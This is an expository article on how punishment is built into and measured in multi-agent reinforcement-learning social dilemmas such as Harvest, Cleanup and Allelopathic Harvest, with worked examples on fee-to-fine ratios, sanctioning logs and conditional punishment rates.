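# Measuring sanctioning behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement-learning social dilemmas

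## Social dilemmas with learning agents, and why punishment has to be measured

In a social dilemma, each member of a group has a reason to act selfishly, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Shared fisheries and irrigation systems are examples. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study these dilemmas by placing several learning programs, or agents, in a simulated world and recording what behaviour develops. Many of these worlds include an action that harms another agent, usually a short beam that makes its target lose some reward or time. The idea comes from human groups, which often sustain cooperation by punishing those who do not contribute. Such punishment is a form of sanction, an act by which one agent shows approval or disapproval of another's conduct, with some consequence for the other. Nearly all the work with learning agents concerns punishment.

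### A public goods game in numbers

Each of four players has 10 points and either puts them all into a common pot or keeps them all. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four players, regardless of who contributed. Each player ends with 20 points if everyone contributes and 10 if nobody does. But each contributed point returns only half a point to the player who contributed it. If one player keeps the 10 points while the other three contribute, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Whatever the others do, a player gets 5 more points by keeping than by contributing, so a self-interested player defects and free-rides on the rest.

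Now suppose each contributor can pay 1 point (the fee) to take 3 points (the fine) from a defector. If all three contributors punish, the lone defector drops from 25 to 16, which is less than the 20 that contributing would have brought. Punishment lowers the payoff of defection and so removes the original temptation, as *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) explains, but both sides lose reward. In the example, the group earns 70 points in a round with one unpunished defector and only 58 if the other three punish. The total reaches 80 only if the defector contributes afterwards. Punishment is also likely to fail where the fee exceeds the fine, even if every cooperator is willing to pay, as *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) points out.

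Not every cooperator will punish. A contributor who leaves the punishing to others ends the round with 15 points, while the punishers end with 14. If two of the three contributors don't punish, the defector loses only 3 points and keeps 22, which makes defecting profitable again. Benefiting from the cooperation that punishment produces while leaving others to punish is called second-order free-riding. It is itself a social dilemma, because funding incentives "constitutes another public good", as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) puts it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) analyses the general case for learning agents. Punishers in its model contribute like anyone else and give up an extra amount *k* to impose a punishment *p* on defectors, so they always earn less than agents that only contribute. The analysis also includes a stricter type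 of punisher, which gives up a further *αk* to impose *αp* on contributors who fail to punish. Second-order free-riders then no longer escape punishment, but an observer who sees only the punishments could easily mistake those imposed on contributors for errors.

### Learning agents and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, which in this field is usually a neural network. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), for instance, each network estimates the long-run reward of every available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Each agent learns independently and treats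 the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing as the others learn. Agents are not told that the beam is a punishment. A fined agent can learn only from the drop in its reward, which it has to connect with something it did shortly before.

The formal setting is the partially observable Markov game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it by the following parts. There are *N* players and a set of states; a state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation function gives each player its own partial view of the state (in their games, a small colour image of the 15 × 15 cells around the agent). Each player has a set of actions, such as moving, turning and firing. The current state and the joint action of all players determine the probabilities of the next state. Each player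 *i* then receives its own reward $r^i$, and its policy maps what it observes to probabilities over its actions. An agent learns to maximise its expected discounted return from the starting state $s_0$:

$$V^i(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Researchers usually report returns without discounting. An agent's return is then the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the game from start to reset), and the collective return is the sum of all agents' returns.

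### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

In the public goods example a player defects by making one choice, but no single step in a simulated world is a defection, because an action such as picking an apple may be harmless or very harmful depending on what else the agent does. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of those policies have the structure of a classic dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their definition covered two players, and Hughes and colleagues extended it to any number.

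They write $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ for the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies in a group with ℓ cooperators. For the player who is still choosing, what matters is how many *others* cooperate. So let $C(x)=R_c(x+1)$ be the payoff for joining *x* other cooperators and $D(x)=R_d(x)$ the payoff for defecting against them. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

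1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
3. Defection pays at one end of the range or at both. Under *fear*, $D(x) > C(x)$ when *x* is small, so that a cooperator among defectors does worse than they do. Under *greed*, $D(x) > C(x)$ when *x* is large, so that exploiting cooperators beats joining them.

Fear and greed are names for inequalities here, and the definition presupposes no feelings. A Schelling diagram draws the two curves, with the number of other cooperators along the bottom and payoff up the side. The public goods game gives these values:

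| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, no punishment | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Keep, no punishment | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Contribute, all contributors punish | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Keep, all contributors punish | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

At each position along the bottom of such a diagram, the higher curve shows which choice has the higher payoff. Without punishment, the curve for keeping is higher everywhere, so the game has both fear and greed, and the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes. With punishment, the curves meet at two other contributors, and beyond that point contributing has the higher payoff. This removes greed but not fear, because a lone contributor now faces three defectors and loses some of its payoff by fining each of them. In this example, punishment can sustain cooperation but cannot start it. The lower two rows assume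 that everyone who contributes also punishes, an assumption that second-order free-riding undermines.

Nobody can calculate these curves for a video-game-like world, so researchers estimate them by simulation. Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors by altering the game. In one environment they stopped some agents from gathering apples where apples were sparse, and in another they stopped some agents from cleaning. The resulting diagram describes the incentives between the policies the researchers chose to compare. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that use the beam with agents that do not, and late in training the curve for using it was higher at every point. The Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing course alone) was therefore for all agents to fire, although the average return was highest when seven agents in the group did not fire.

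The definition has become standard. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, checked a suite of fast simulated environments against it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that the definition's conditions also hold when people play one of the games. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, apply the conditions to worlds with hidden rules, played by language models.

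### The rules of Harvest, Cleanup and Allelopathic Harvest

Three grid-based games recur throughout this literature. In each, agents can punish one another with a beam, but the penalty for firing it and its effect on the target differ between studies.

In Harvest, which Perolat and colleagues call the commons game, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Apples grow back faster when other apples are near. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three apples lie within two cells, 0.02 with two apples, 0.005 with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps with three or more apples nearby and 200 with one. Once agents have stripped an area, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive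 reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant, HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches, and a patch is lost for the rest of the episode once its last apple is picked.

In Cleanup, apples are again worth 1 point, but they grow in a field only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and the apples' growth rate falls in proportion until, at saturation, none grow. The episode starts with the river past that point, so an agent has to clean it before anyone can collect apples. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the agent away from the apples while others collect them. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which agents are tempted to contribute too little, unlike Harvest, a commons dilemma in which they are tempted to take too much.

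Both games are also intertemporal, meaning that defecting is the best policy over the next few steps and the damage comes later. The difference between the games matters for punishment. In Harvest, a fine can penalise an agent when and where it overharvests, long before the shortage would. Hughes and colleagues argue that fines have no such direct effect in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

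Allelopathic Harvest adds a disagreement about what the group should do. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 24 players and berries of five colours. Agents eat ripe berries and can replant unripe ones in another colour. The more berries share a colour, the faster that colour ripens, so everyone gains if the map approaches a monoculture. But each agent earns 2 points for berries of its favourite colour and 1 for the rest, and favourites differ. This creates a free-rider problem, because planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and a start-up problem, because early planting is wasted if the others settle on a different colour. Even when all the agents preferred the same colour, they stopped working towards the monoculture once about 58% of the berries were one colour.

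*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a smaller version with 16 agents, three colours and 384 berry sites. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green; none prefers blue. Berries grow three times as fast when all the plants are one colour as when the colours are evenly split. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so others can recognise a likely free-rider without having watched it. The widely used benchmark *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the 16 agents and the two preferences but changes the growth rate, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

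### What returns and counts leave out

A rise in a group's collective return while its agents fire their beams does not show that punishment has taught the free-riders to behave. Perolat and colleagues observed such a rise in Harvest. For roughly the first 900 episodes, their agents wandered among plentiful apples and gave up firing, since it brought them nothing. Then they became efficient harvesters and depleted the apples, until they were collecting less than half of what they had gathered by moving at random. From about episode 1,500, the return recovered and slightly passed its original level, while the agents hit one another more and more often. Perolat and colleagues explain that each hit removed a competitor for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time and the apples could grow back. The beam mattered, because without it the agents learned much less sustainable policies,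 but this explanation does not require any agent to have learned restraint from being hit.

Return can also hide an improvement. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents in Harvest an internal penalty for earning less than others, and these agents policed overharvesting effectively. But each successful fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the punisher, cancelling the value of 51 apples. The group harvested sustainably but lost much of the proceeds to fines. Collective return combines these two effects, and researchers can distinguish them only by recording apples eaten separately.

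Counting punishments does not solve the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a pseudoreward (an extra reward inside the learning rule) for punishing as the rest of the group does. In Allelopathic Harvest, returns rose while the number of beam hits stayed about the same. In a version of Cleanup, returns and hits rose together. They conclude that the gain must come from changes in how agents use the beam, which can also drive rivals away from food. In Gathering, an earlier two-player apple game, Leibo and colleagues used the rate of beam use to measure defection, because agents' only reason to fire was to keep the apples for themselves.

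A count near zero is no easier to interpret. When Köster and colleagues started Allelopathic Harvest with a finished monoculture, the agents ate as much as the game allows and never fired, because they had nothing left to fight over. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, the agents also learned to stop firing early in training, but their food supply then collapsed.

Perolat and colleagues concluded in 2017 that in systems with mixed incentives there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system". A single agent's return shows its progress, but the agents in a group can all become more skilled while each receives a lower return. Perolat and colleagues therefore reported four measures: efficiency (the collective return per time step), equality, sustainability and peace. Hughes and colleagues repeated the point a year later and added the amount of waste cleaned, and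 *SocialJax* likewise pairs return with a behavioural measure designed for each game. These additions describe the group better, but they reveal little about punishment. Of the original four measures, only peace responds directly to the beam. It measures how much time agents spend in play rather than in time-out, regardless of whether the agents in time-out had been stripping the last apples or leaving them to grow.

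## How a punishment action is built into a simulation

Some punishment beams put their target in time-out, and a measure such as peace suits only these. Other beams take points or leave a visible mark, and one recent design uses no beam. The design determines what the punisher and the target each lose and whether a selfish agent has any reason to punish, and both affect what a count of punishments measures.

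### Five designs

In Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, the beam reaches 10 cells ahead and is 5 cells wide. Any agent in its path leaves the game for 25 steps. Neither side gains or loses points directly, but the target misses the apples it could have picked, and the punisher loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. In earlier experiments, people could pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues consider a time-out more realistic because it acts within the game and not only on the scores. Its severity also depends on the surroundings, since a target removed from a full patch misses far more apples than one removed from bare ground.

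Hughes and colleagues returned to fees and fines. An agent that hits another with the punishment action loses 1 point, and the target loses 50 regardless of how many apples are growing. A miss carries no fee. The target stays where it is and can keep picking apples. In the experiments with inequity-averse agents, each agent also observes a running total of every player's recent rewards, in which a fine appears as a sudden drop.

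Marks allow agents to recognise an offender after the offence. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a foraging game with 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. A berry is worth 4 points to a healthy agent but only 1 point to a poisoned one, and the poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the bad berry. In some conditions certain berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one changes colour. Every agent except the bearer can see this mark. An agent that hits another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target carries a mark, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group as a whole loses 20 points when an agent punishes a marked target and 55 when it punishes an unmarked one.

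In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it as already punished. If another hit follows within 50 steps, the target loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps; otherwise the mark fades. Vinitsky and colleagues list no point deduction for firing, but an agent cannot move and fire in the same step and must wait between shots. The beam reaches three cells ahead, in three parallel lanes, and stops at the first agent it meets. The software broadcasts to the whole group every punishment and every opportunity to punish that an agent passed up. A log for this design should record whether each hit was a first or second hit, because a simple total counts a freeze the same as a removal with a 10-point loss.

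In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) deduct points directly from both agents, without a beam, whenever one punishes another within its field of view. The punisher loses *wc* and the target loses *wδ*, where *c* and *δ* are their respective largest possible deductions and the intensity *w* lies between 0 and 1. A separate network sets the intensity. It learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward, and assigns higher probabilities to more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is above the average for all possible actions. The most harmful action draws an intensity of 1 and milder defections draw less. In a modified public goods game, keeping everything drew an intensity of 1, two small partial contributions drew 0.79 and 0.70, and a full contribution drew no punishment.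 The sum of the intensities is a better measure than a count of punishments, which would treat the first three alike.

| Design | Punisher pays | Target loses | Fine ÷ fee | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out beam (Perolat and colleagues) | Time | 25 steps out of play | No fee or fine | The target's absence |
| Fining beam (Hughes and colleagues) | 1 point per hit | 50 points | 50 | Running totals of rewards |
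| Marking design, unmarked target (Köster and colleagues) | 20 points | 35 points | 1.75 | No mark |
| Marking design, marked target (Köster and colleagues) | 20 points, but receives 35 | 35 points | 1.75 before the payment; no net fee after it | A mark, until the hit |
| Two-stage beam (Vinitsky and colleagues) | Time | 25 steps frozen; on a second hit, 10 points and 25 steps out of play | No stated fee | A mark after the first hit, and a broadcast of all punishments |
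| Direct deduction (Tang and colleagues) | *wc* | *wδ* | 1, because *c* = *δ* in every game | Nothing on the map |

### Whether a miss costs anything

The number of points an agent loses for a miss can determine whether it ever learns to use the beam. Untrained agents act almost at random, so with the 8 to 10 actions available in Hughes and colleagues' games, an agent would fire roughly 100 to 125 times in a 1,000-step episode, and most shots would hit nobody. Without a deduction for misses, the agent loses only time. If one point is deducted for every shot, it loses 100 points or more per episode, which gives it a strong reason to stop using the beam before it has discovered what a hit does.

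Researchers cannot assume that public code follows the published rule. For example, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* is an open-source reimplementation of Cleanup and Harvest, and the parameters in the 2018 paper do not establish how much reward an agent loses by firing its beam in that code. Researchers can check by placing one agent in front of empty ground, making it fire, and reading its reward. A reward of zero matches Hughes and colleagues' description, while −1 means that the code penalises firing the beam even when it hits no one. A study should report which version it used, because firing rates from the two are not comparable.

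### When a selfish agent gains by punishing

Suppose an agent spends *T* steps chasing and aiming, and would otherwise have earned *g* points per step. It pays a fee *f*, may receive a payment *b*, and collects food worth *s* points that the target would have taken. Leaving aside any later change in the target's behaviour, the agent gains if

$$b+s>f+gT.$$

The term *gT* is the opportunity cost. The expression omits later changes because the whole group shares their benefit and a learning agent struggles to connect them with a hit it made long before.

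With the time-out beam, *b* and *f* are both zero, so the punisher's net gain depends on how scarce apples are. Say a rival picks an apple every five steps. Its time-out then leaves five apples for others. If the punisher gets two of them but missed one during a five-step chase, it ends up one apple ahead. Where apples are plentiful, *s* is close to zero, because the punisher already has as many as it can pick. This fits the behaviour of Perolat and colleagues' agents, which went back to using the beam only once apples were scarce.

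The fining beam never benefits the punisher immediately. The target keeps its position and continues eating, so *s* is zero, and the punisher loses 1 point and some time. A selfish agent can recover this loss only if the target later takes fewer apples.

In the marking design, whether punishment is profitable depends on the target. Berries grow back quickly, so there is little competition for them and *s* is again near zero. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, which equals 3.75 berries for a healthy punisher, so it is profitable if the chase takes less time than eating that many. A poisoned punisher earns only 1 point per berry, so for it the hit is worth 15 berries. Poisoned agents therefore have more reason to enforce the taboo than healthy ones, even though they may have broken it themselves. Hitting an unmarked agent always loses 20 points. An agent that cannot yet tell marked from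 unmarked agents earns 35*m* − 20 per hit on average, where *m* is the share of marked agents among those it hits. Ignoring the time spent, indiscriminate punishment is therefore profitable as long as more than 57% of those agents are marked.

The two-stage beam freezes a competitor and has no stated penalty for the agent that uses it. Selfish agents can therefore gain from using it wherever they compete for food, as they can with a time-out.

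In Tang and colleagues' design, punishing takes no time and removes nobody, so its only immediate effect on a selfish punisher is the fee. A fixed rule, rather than the agent's learned policy, sets the probability of punishing and lowers it when past punishments have failed to reduce defection. The network sets the intensity. The fee is still part of the reward from which the policy learns, but the policy can avoid it only indirectly, by acting so that others defect less or are out of view. The number of punishments in these experiments therefore reflects the rule and the amount of defection, and is weak evidence of whether agents would learn to punish by themselves.

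### Counts when researchers pay agents to punish

Rewarding agents for punishing gives them a reason to punish that has nothing to do with cooperation, so the number of punishments partly reflects that reward. In Köster and colleagues' game, hits on marked agents rose early in training, which they interpret as growing skill at enforcement. The agents were getting better at hitting marked targets, but each such hit also earned them a reward worth nearly four berries, and reinforcement learning would increase any equally rewarded activity. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of this reward because it compares groups that have both marks and rewards for punishing with a group that has neither, and includes no group with marks alone.

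Paid hits can never outnumber the taboo berries eaten, because a punisher collects its 35 points only for hitting a marked agent, and each hit removes the mark. Adding a second taboo berry raised both numbers early in training. When agents later eat fewer taboo berries, the number of paid hits has to fall, even if agents are just as ready to punish. Dividing hits by opportunities to punish avoids this problem.

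Tang and colleagues object that a direct reward for punishing is "clearly unrealistic". But the reward is part of Köster and colleagues' set-up, because they study how agents learn to enforce a rule that the environment supplies. The 20-point loss for hitting an unmarked agent gives their agents a reason to be accurate. The objection is stronger against anyone who reads the resulting counts as evidence that selfish agents will punish at a loss to themselves without such a reward.

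Rewards and penalties for punishing can also be built into the learning rule. In Vinitsky and colleagues' work, each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent sees. An agent that hits another receives a pseudoreward of α if the classifier predicted punishment and loses β if it did not. In Allelopathic Harvest, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, so punishing with the group earned a tenth of the reward for a favourite berry. In their version of Cleanup, the values were 1 and 2, and punishing with the group earned as much as an apple. The larger reward may be why hits rose in Cleanup but not in Allelopathic Harvest. Two games are weak evidence, though, because they differ in many other ways, including how agents compete for food. Vinitsky and colleagues leave the pseudoreward out of the collective return, so it does not inflate the group's measured success.

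A large enough pseudoreward for punishing can keep agents from learning the game itself. Tang and colleagues ran a version of this classifier method in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Because the group has only two agents, once both punish everything, each classifier predicts punishment everywhere and every punishment earns the pseudoreward. Tang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the result may depend on their settings. Still, it shows how a very high punishment count can arise without any working norm.

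Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents do not receive a reward for punishing as such, but their learning rule has a similar effect. In its simplest form, an agent that dislikes earning less than others maximises

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0),$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, *N* is the number of agents, and α (unrelated to the pseudoreward above) sets the strength of the dislike. Hughes and colleagues had their best results with α = 5 in groups of five. Suppose an agent has 10 points, one rival has 20 and the other three have 10 each. The agent's internal score is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. If it fines the rival, it drops to 9 points and the rival to −30. It is now 1 point behind each of the other three, and its internal score is 9 − 3.75 = 5.25. The fine cost it a point in the game and gained it 7.75 internally. It would have gained just as much if the rival had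 earned its lead by harvesting with restraint, so the number of fines partly reflects how unequal the rewards are.

### The ratio of fine to fee is not a measure of effect

Experimental economists often call the ratio of fine to fee the "effectiveness" of punishment. By that measure, Hughes and colleagues' beam, at 50, is far more effective than Köster and colleagues', at 1.75. But the ratio only measures how much reward the target loses for each unit the punisher gives up, and a punishment with a high ratio may not change anyone's behaviour.

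Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, model an institution that spends an amount θ on each defector, who then loses *â*θ. They call *â* the efficiency of punishment, but usage is not uniform, since they label rewards "effective" or "ineffective" depending on whether the corresponding ratio is above or below 1. When agents respond strongly to differences in payoff, the best amount to spend is either zero or close to the point where the fine cancels the advantage of defecting. To cancel an advantage of 6 points, the fine has to be about 6 whatever the ratio, so a higher ratio lets the institution spend less without making the deterrent stronger. With a ratio of 3, the institution spends 2 points and the total loss is 8, compared with 6 points spent and a total loss of 12 when the ratio is 1.

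*Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) defines "efficiency" as the level of cooperation divided by the average cost of maintaining it. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses "punishment effectiveness" to mean the effect of punishment on the group. This effect depended less than expected on the parameters of the punishment itself.

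Other work has varied the fine while keeping the fee constant. *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) tested this on people playing a snowdrift game, in which one player's work benefits everyone. Larger fines increased cooperation when its cost was 80% of the benefit, but worked no better than small ones when the cost was 20%. In the spatial model of *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), some players defect but punish other defectors. A moderate fine allowed these players to drive out the defectors who did not punish. With a very large fine, the punishers died out and the population returned to its state without punishment.

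Tang and colleagues' five-player public goods game shows most clearly that a higher fine-to-fee ratio does not always produce more cooperation. Full cooperation failed to develop with a fine of 0.2 and a fee of 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. Everyone cooperated with a fine of 0.3 and a fee of 1.4, although the ratio was only about 0.21. The larger fine was enough to deter defection, and the high fee did little harm because a fixed rule decided when to punish. Agents that had to learn whether to punish would probably not have accepted a fee almost five times the fine.

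## Counting sanctions and finding out whom they hit

Punishment gives an agent a reason to contribute only if free-riders receive more of it than contributors do. If agents punish both at the same rate, a free-rider that starts contributing will be punished just as often as before. A list of punishments is not enough to show whether free-riders are punished at a higher rate, because it omits the occasions when an agent could have punished another but didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues record both the punishments and these occasions, and researchers can use their notation to turn counts into rates.

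### The log of sanctioning opportunities

Vinitsky and colleagues add three things to the Markov game.

1. For each state *s*, the set $\mathcal{J}(s)$ contains every ordered pair (*i*, *j*) in which agent *i* is able to punish agent *j* at that moment. Each such pair is a sanctioning opportunity. In their games, *i*'s beam has to be ready to fire and *j* has to be within range. The order matters, since *i* may be facing *j* while *j* looks the other way.
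2. The context $C(s,i,j)$ is what the possible punisher knows when it decides. In principle this is everything *i* has seen and done so far. In the experiments it is only *i*'s current image of the surroundings.
3. The indicator $\mathcal{Z}(s,\vec a,i,j)$ equals 1 if the agents' joint action $\vec a$ includes *i* hitting *j*, and 0 if it does not.

Together they give a log with one entry for each opportunity:

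$$\mathcal{B}(s,\vec a)=\{(i,j,c,z) : (i,j)\in\mathcal{J}(s),\; c=C(s,i,j),\; z=\mathcal{Z}(s,\vec a,i,j)\}$$

Every agent receives these entries one step later, wherever it is on the map. The log doesn't include any agent's rewards or policy, which Vinitsky and colleagues see as one advantage. Companies may want to keep their systems' reward functions private, and human drivers cannot publish theirs, but anyone nearby can hear a sanction such as a car horn.

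Suppose agent 3 has agents 7 and 9 in range and hits only agent 7. The log gains the entries (3, 7, *c*, 1) and (3, 9, *c*, 0). Both contain the same image *c*, which doesn't show whether the entry is about agent 7 or agent 9, so a program trained on the images alone would receive the same image with opposite labels. Vinitsky and colleagues count up to 1,600 events in a 100-step segment with 16 agents, so the training procedure seems to keep at most one event per agent per step. Researchers who want to know which agents are hit should also log the target's identity and visible behaviour.

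A beam fired at empty ground is not recorded, since there was no opportunity to punish. It is less clear how a near miss is recorded, because the definition sets *z* to 1 only if the beam reaches its target, while the training procedure takes the label from whether the agent fired at the next step. A shot that a moving target evades could therefore be recorded as a punishment.

### Not punishing counts as approval

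Vinitsky and colleagues call an entry with *z* = 1 a disapproval event and an entry with *z* = 0 an approval event. The agents have no separate action for showing approval, so a learner needs the zeros to find out what the group tolerates. But an agent may not fire for reasons other than approval, such as that it is picking a berry, has not yet learned to aim, or leaves punishing to others. A second-order free-rider, which leaves punishing to others, is therefore logged as approving of nearly everything. Conversely, an agent that fires to drive a rival away from a berry is logged as disapproving of the rival's conduct.

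Vinitsky and colleagues defend counting hits as sanctions regardless of motive by comparing them to honking. A driver may honk to warn another of danger, and the other may still feel reproached. They argue that the overall pattern of honking matters because it changes how people drive. This defence works well for the agent that is hit, which loses the same amount whatever the punisher's motive, but less well for an agent that learns from the log when it should punish. That agent will treat a quarrel over food as an expression of the group's standards, and may copy it.

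The number of opportunities also grows with the time agents spend in range of each other. If one agent stays in another's range for 20 steps and gets hit on the last, the log holds 19 approvals and one disapproval, a disapproval rate of 5%. If the punisher had fired on the first step and the two had then separated, the rate would have been 100%. Agents that stay near others longer will therefore seem to receive more approval. A researcher can check for this by also counting encounters, treating each unbroken stretch of steps in range as a single opportunity.

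### From counts to rates

A hypothetical log contains 5,000 opportunities to sanction. The possible target was a free-rider in 1,000 of them and a contributor in the other 4,000. Agents sanctioned the target 200 times in each group.

| Possible target | Opportunities | Hits | Hits per opportunity | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Contributor | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 50% |
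| All | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 100% |

The group punishes free-riders and contributors equally often, but a free-rider in range is four times as likely to be hit as a contributor in range. The counts are useful alongside the rates because, however well the agents discriminate, half of their punishment is still misdirected and wastes reward or time.

Hits within one run depend on each other, because the agents learn from them and from one another. Five thousand opportunities from a single run are therefore much weaker evidence than five thousand independent ones. It is safer to calculate the two rates separately for each run and compare them across runs.

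A difference in rates does not prove that agents respond to free-riding either. Suppose they ignore what others have contributed and simply fire more when there is ripe food close by, at 24% of opportunities near food and 4% elsewhere. If free-riders spend most of their time near food, the same totals appear:

| Possible target | Near food | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 192 hits in 800 | 8 hits in 200 | 200 hits in 1,000 |
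| Contributor | 48 hits in 200 | 152 hits in 3,800 | 200 hits in 4,000 |

Within each column, free-riders and contributors are hit at exactly the same rate. An agent that began to contribute but kept standing at the same berry would be hit just as often. Researchers should therefore compare the rates in matching circumstances, for instance with the same amount of ripe food in the punisher's view, before they conclude that the group punishes free-riding itself.

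### The probability of punishment given visible behaviour

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent's colour is the visible sign of its behaviour. They calculate the probability of punishment for each colour by Bayes' rule. The appendix to which they refer for the details does not contain the derivation, but it is short. Write *H* for a hit and *b* for the colour of the possible target, and consider only moments at which there is an opportunity. The probability that both occur can be written in two ways:

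$$P(H\mid b)\,P(b)=P(b\mid H)\,P(H)$$

Dividing by *P*(*b*) gives

$$P(H\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(b)}$$

In the example, half of all hits land on free-riders, 8% of opportunities end in a hit, and free-riders are the possible target in 20% of opportunities. The probability of a hit when the possible target is a free-rider is therefore 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.20. For a contributor, it is 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.05. These are the rates from the table, so anyone with the complete log can get them by dividing each group's hits by its opportunities. Bayes' rule helps when one file lists the colours of the punished agents and another gives the general frequency of each colour.

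The result then depends on whether the general frequency is calculated over all agent-steps or only over occasions when an agent was within somebody's range. Suppose the log covers 16 agents over 1,000 steps, or 16,000 agent-steps, of which free-riders account for 2,000 and contributors for 14,000. Per agent-step, a free-rider takes 0.1 hits and a contributor about 0.014, so the ratio is 7 rather than 4. It is higher because free-riders were within somebody's range 1.75 times as often, and 1.75 × 4 = 7. The ratio of 4 measures how well the punishers discriminate between free-riders and contributors. The ratio of 7 is closer to what a learning agent experiences, because being in range more often is one of the consequences of its behaviour. A study should therefore state which denominator it uses.

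Colour is also an imperfect sign of how an agent behaves. In Allelopathic Harvest every agent starts the episode grey, the colour associated with free-riding, before it has had any chance to plant. When an agent eats, it turns grey with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the monoculture fraction, the share of berry sites that have the most common colour. When half the sites share a colour, an agent that stops planting eats two berries on average before it turns grey, and when 90% do, it eats ten. As the group approaches a monoculture, more agents that no longer plant still carry the dominant colour, and a calculation based on colour counts them as contributors. The Cleanup variant has a fixed allowance, and an agent turns grey only when it eats a 21st apple without cleaning in between.

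Vinitsky and colleagues introduced the sliding probability because, without it, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free-riders. Near a monoculture there is little left to plant, so an agent that turned grey had few ways of getting its colour back, and others mistook it for a free-rider. The agents were responding to how others treated grey agents, but the extra planting did the group little good.

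### Two teaching signals

A single probability of punishment teaches an agent nothing unless it can do better by behaving differently. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore compare pairs of colours and call the differences teaching signals. They take logarithms, so each signal is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$T_1=\log P(H\mid \text{grey})-\log P(H\mid \text{dominant colour})$$

$$T_2=\log P(H\mid \text{second colour})-\log P(H\mid \text{dominant colour})$$

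Suppose red is the most common berry colour and green the second most common, and that grey agents have a 20% chance of being punished, red agents 5% and green agents 10%. With natural logarithms, $T_1$ is log 4, about 1.39, and $T_2$ is log 2, about 0.69. A value of zero would mean that switching colour doesn't change the chance of punishment, and a negative value would mean that agents in the dominant colour are more likely to be punished.

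The two signals correspond to the game's two problems, free-riding and disagreement over which colour to plant. If $T_1$ is positive, an agent takes fewer hits by planting the dominant colour than by living off what others plant, which counters free-riding. The group could still split into two camps that keep recolouring each other's berries. If $T_2$ is also positive, agents that plant green take more hits than agents that plant red, so even those that prefer green berries have a reason to plant red.

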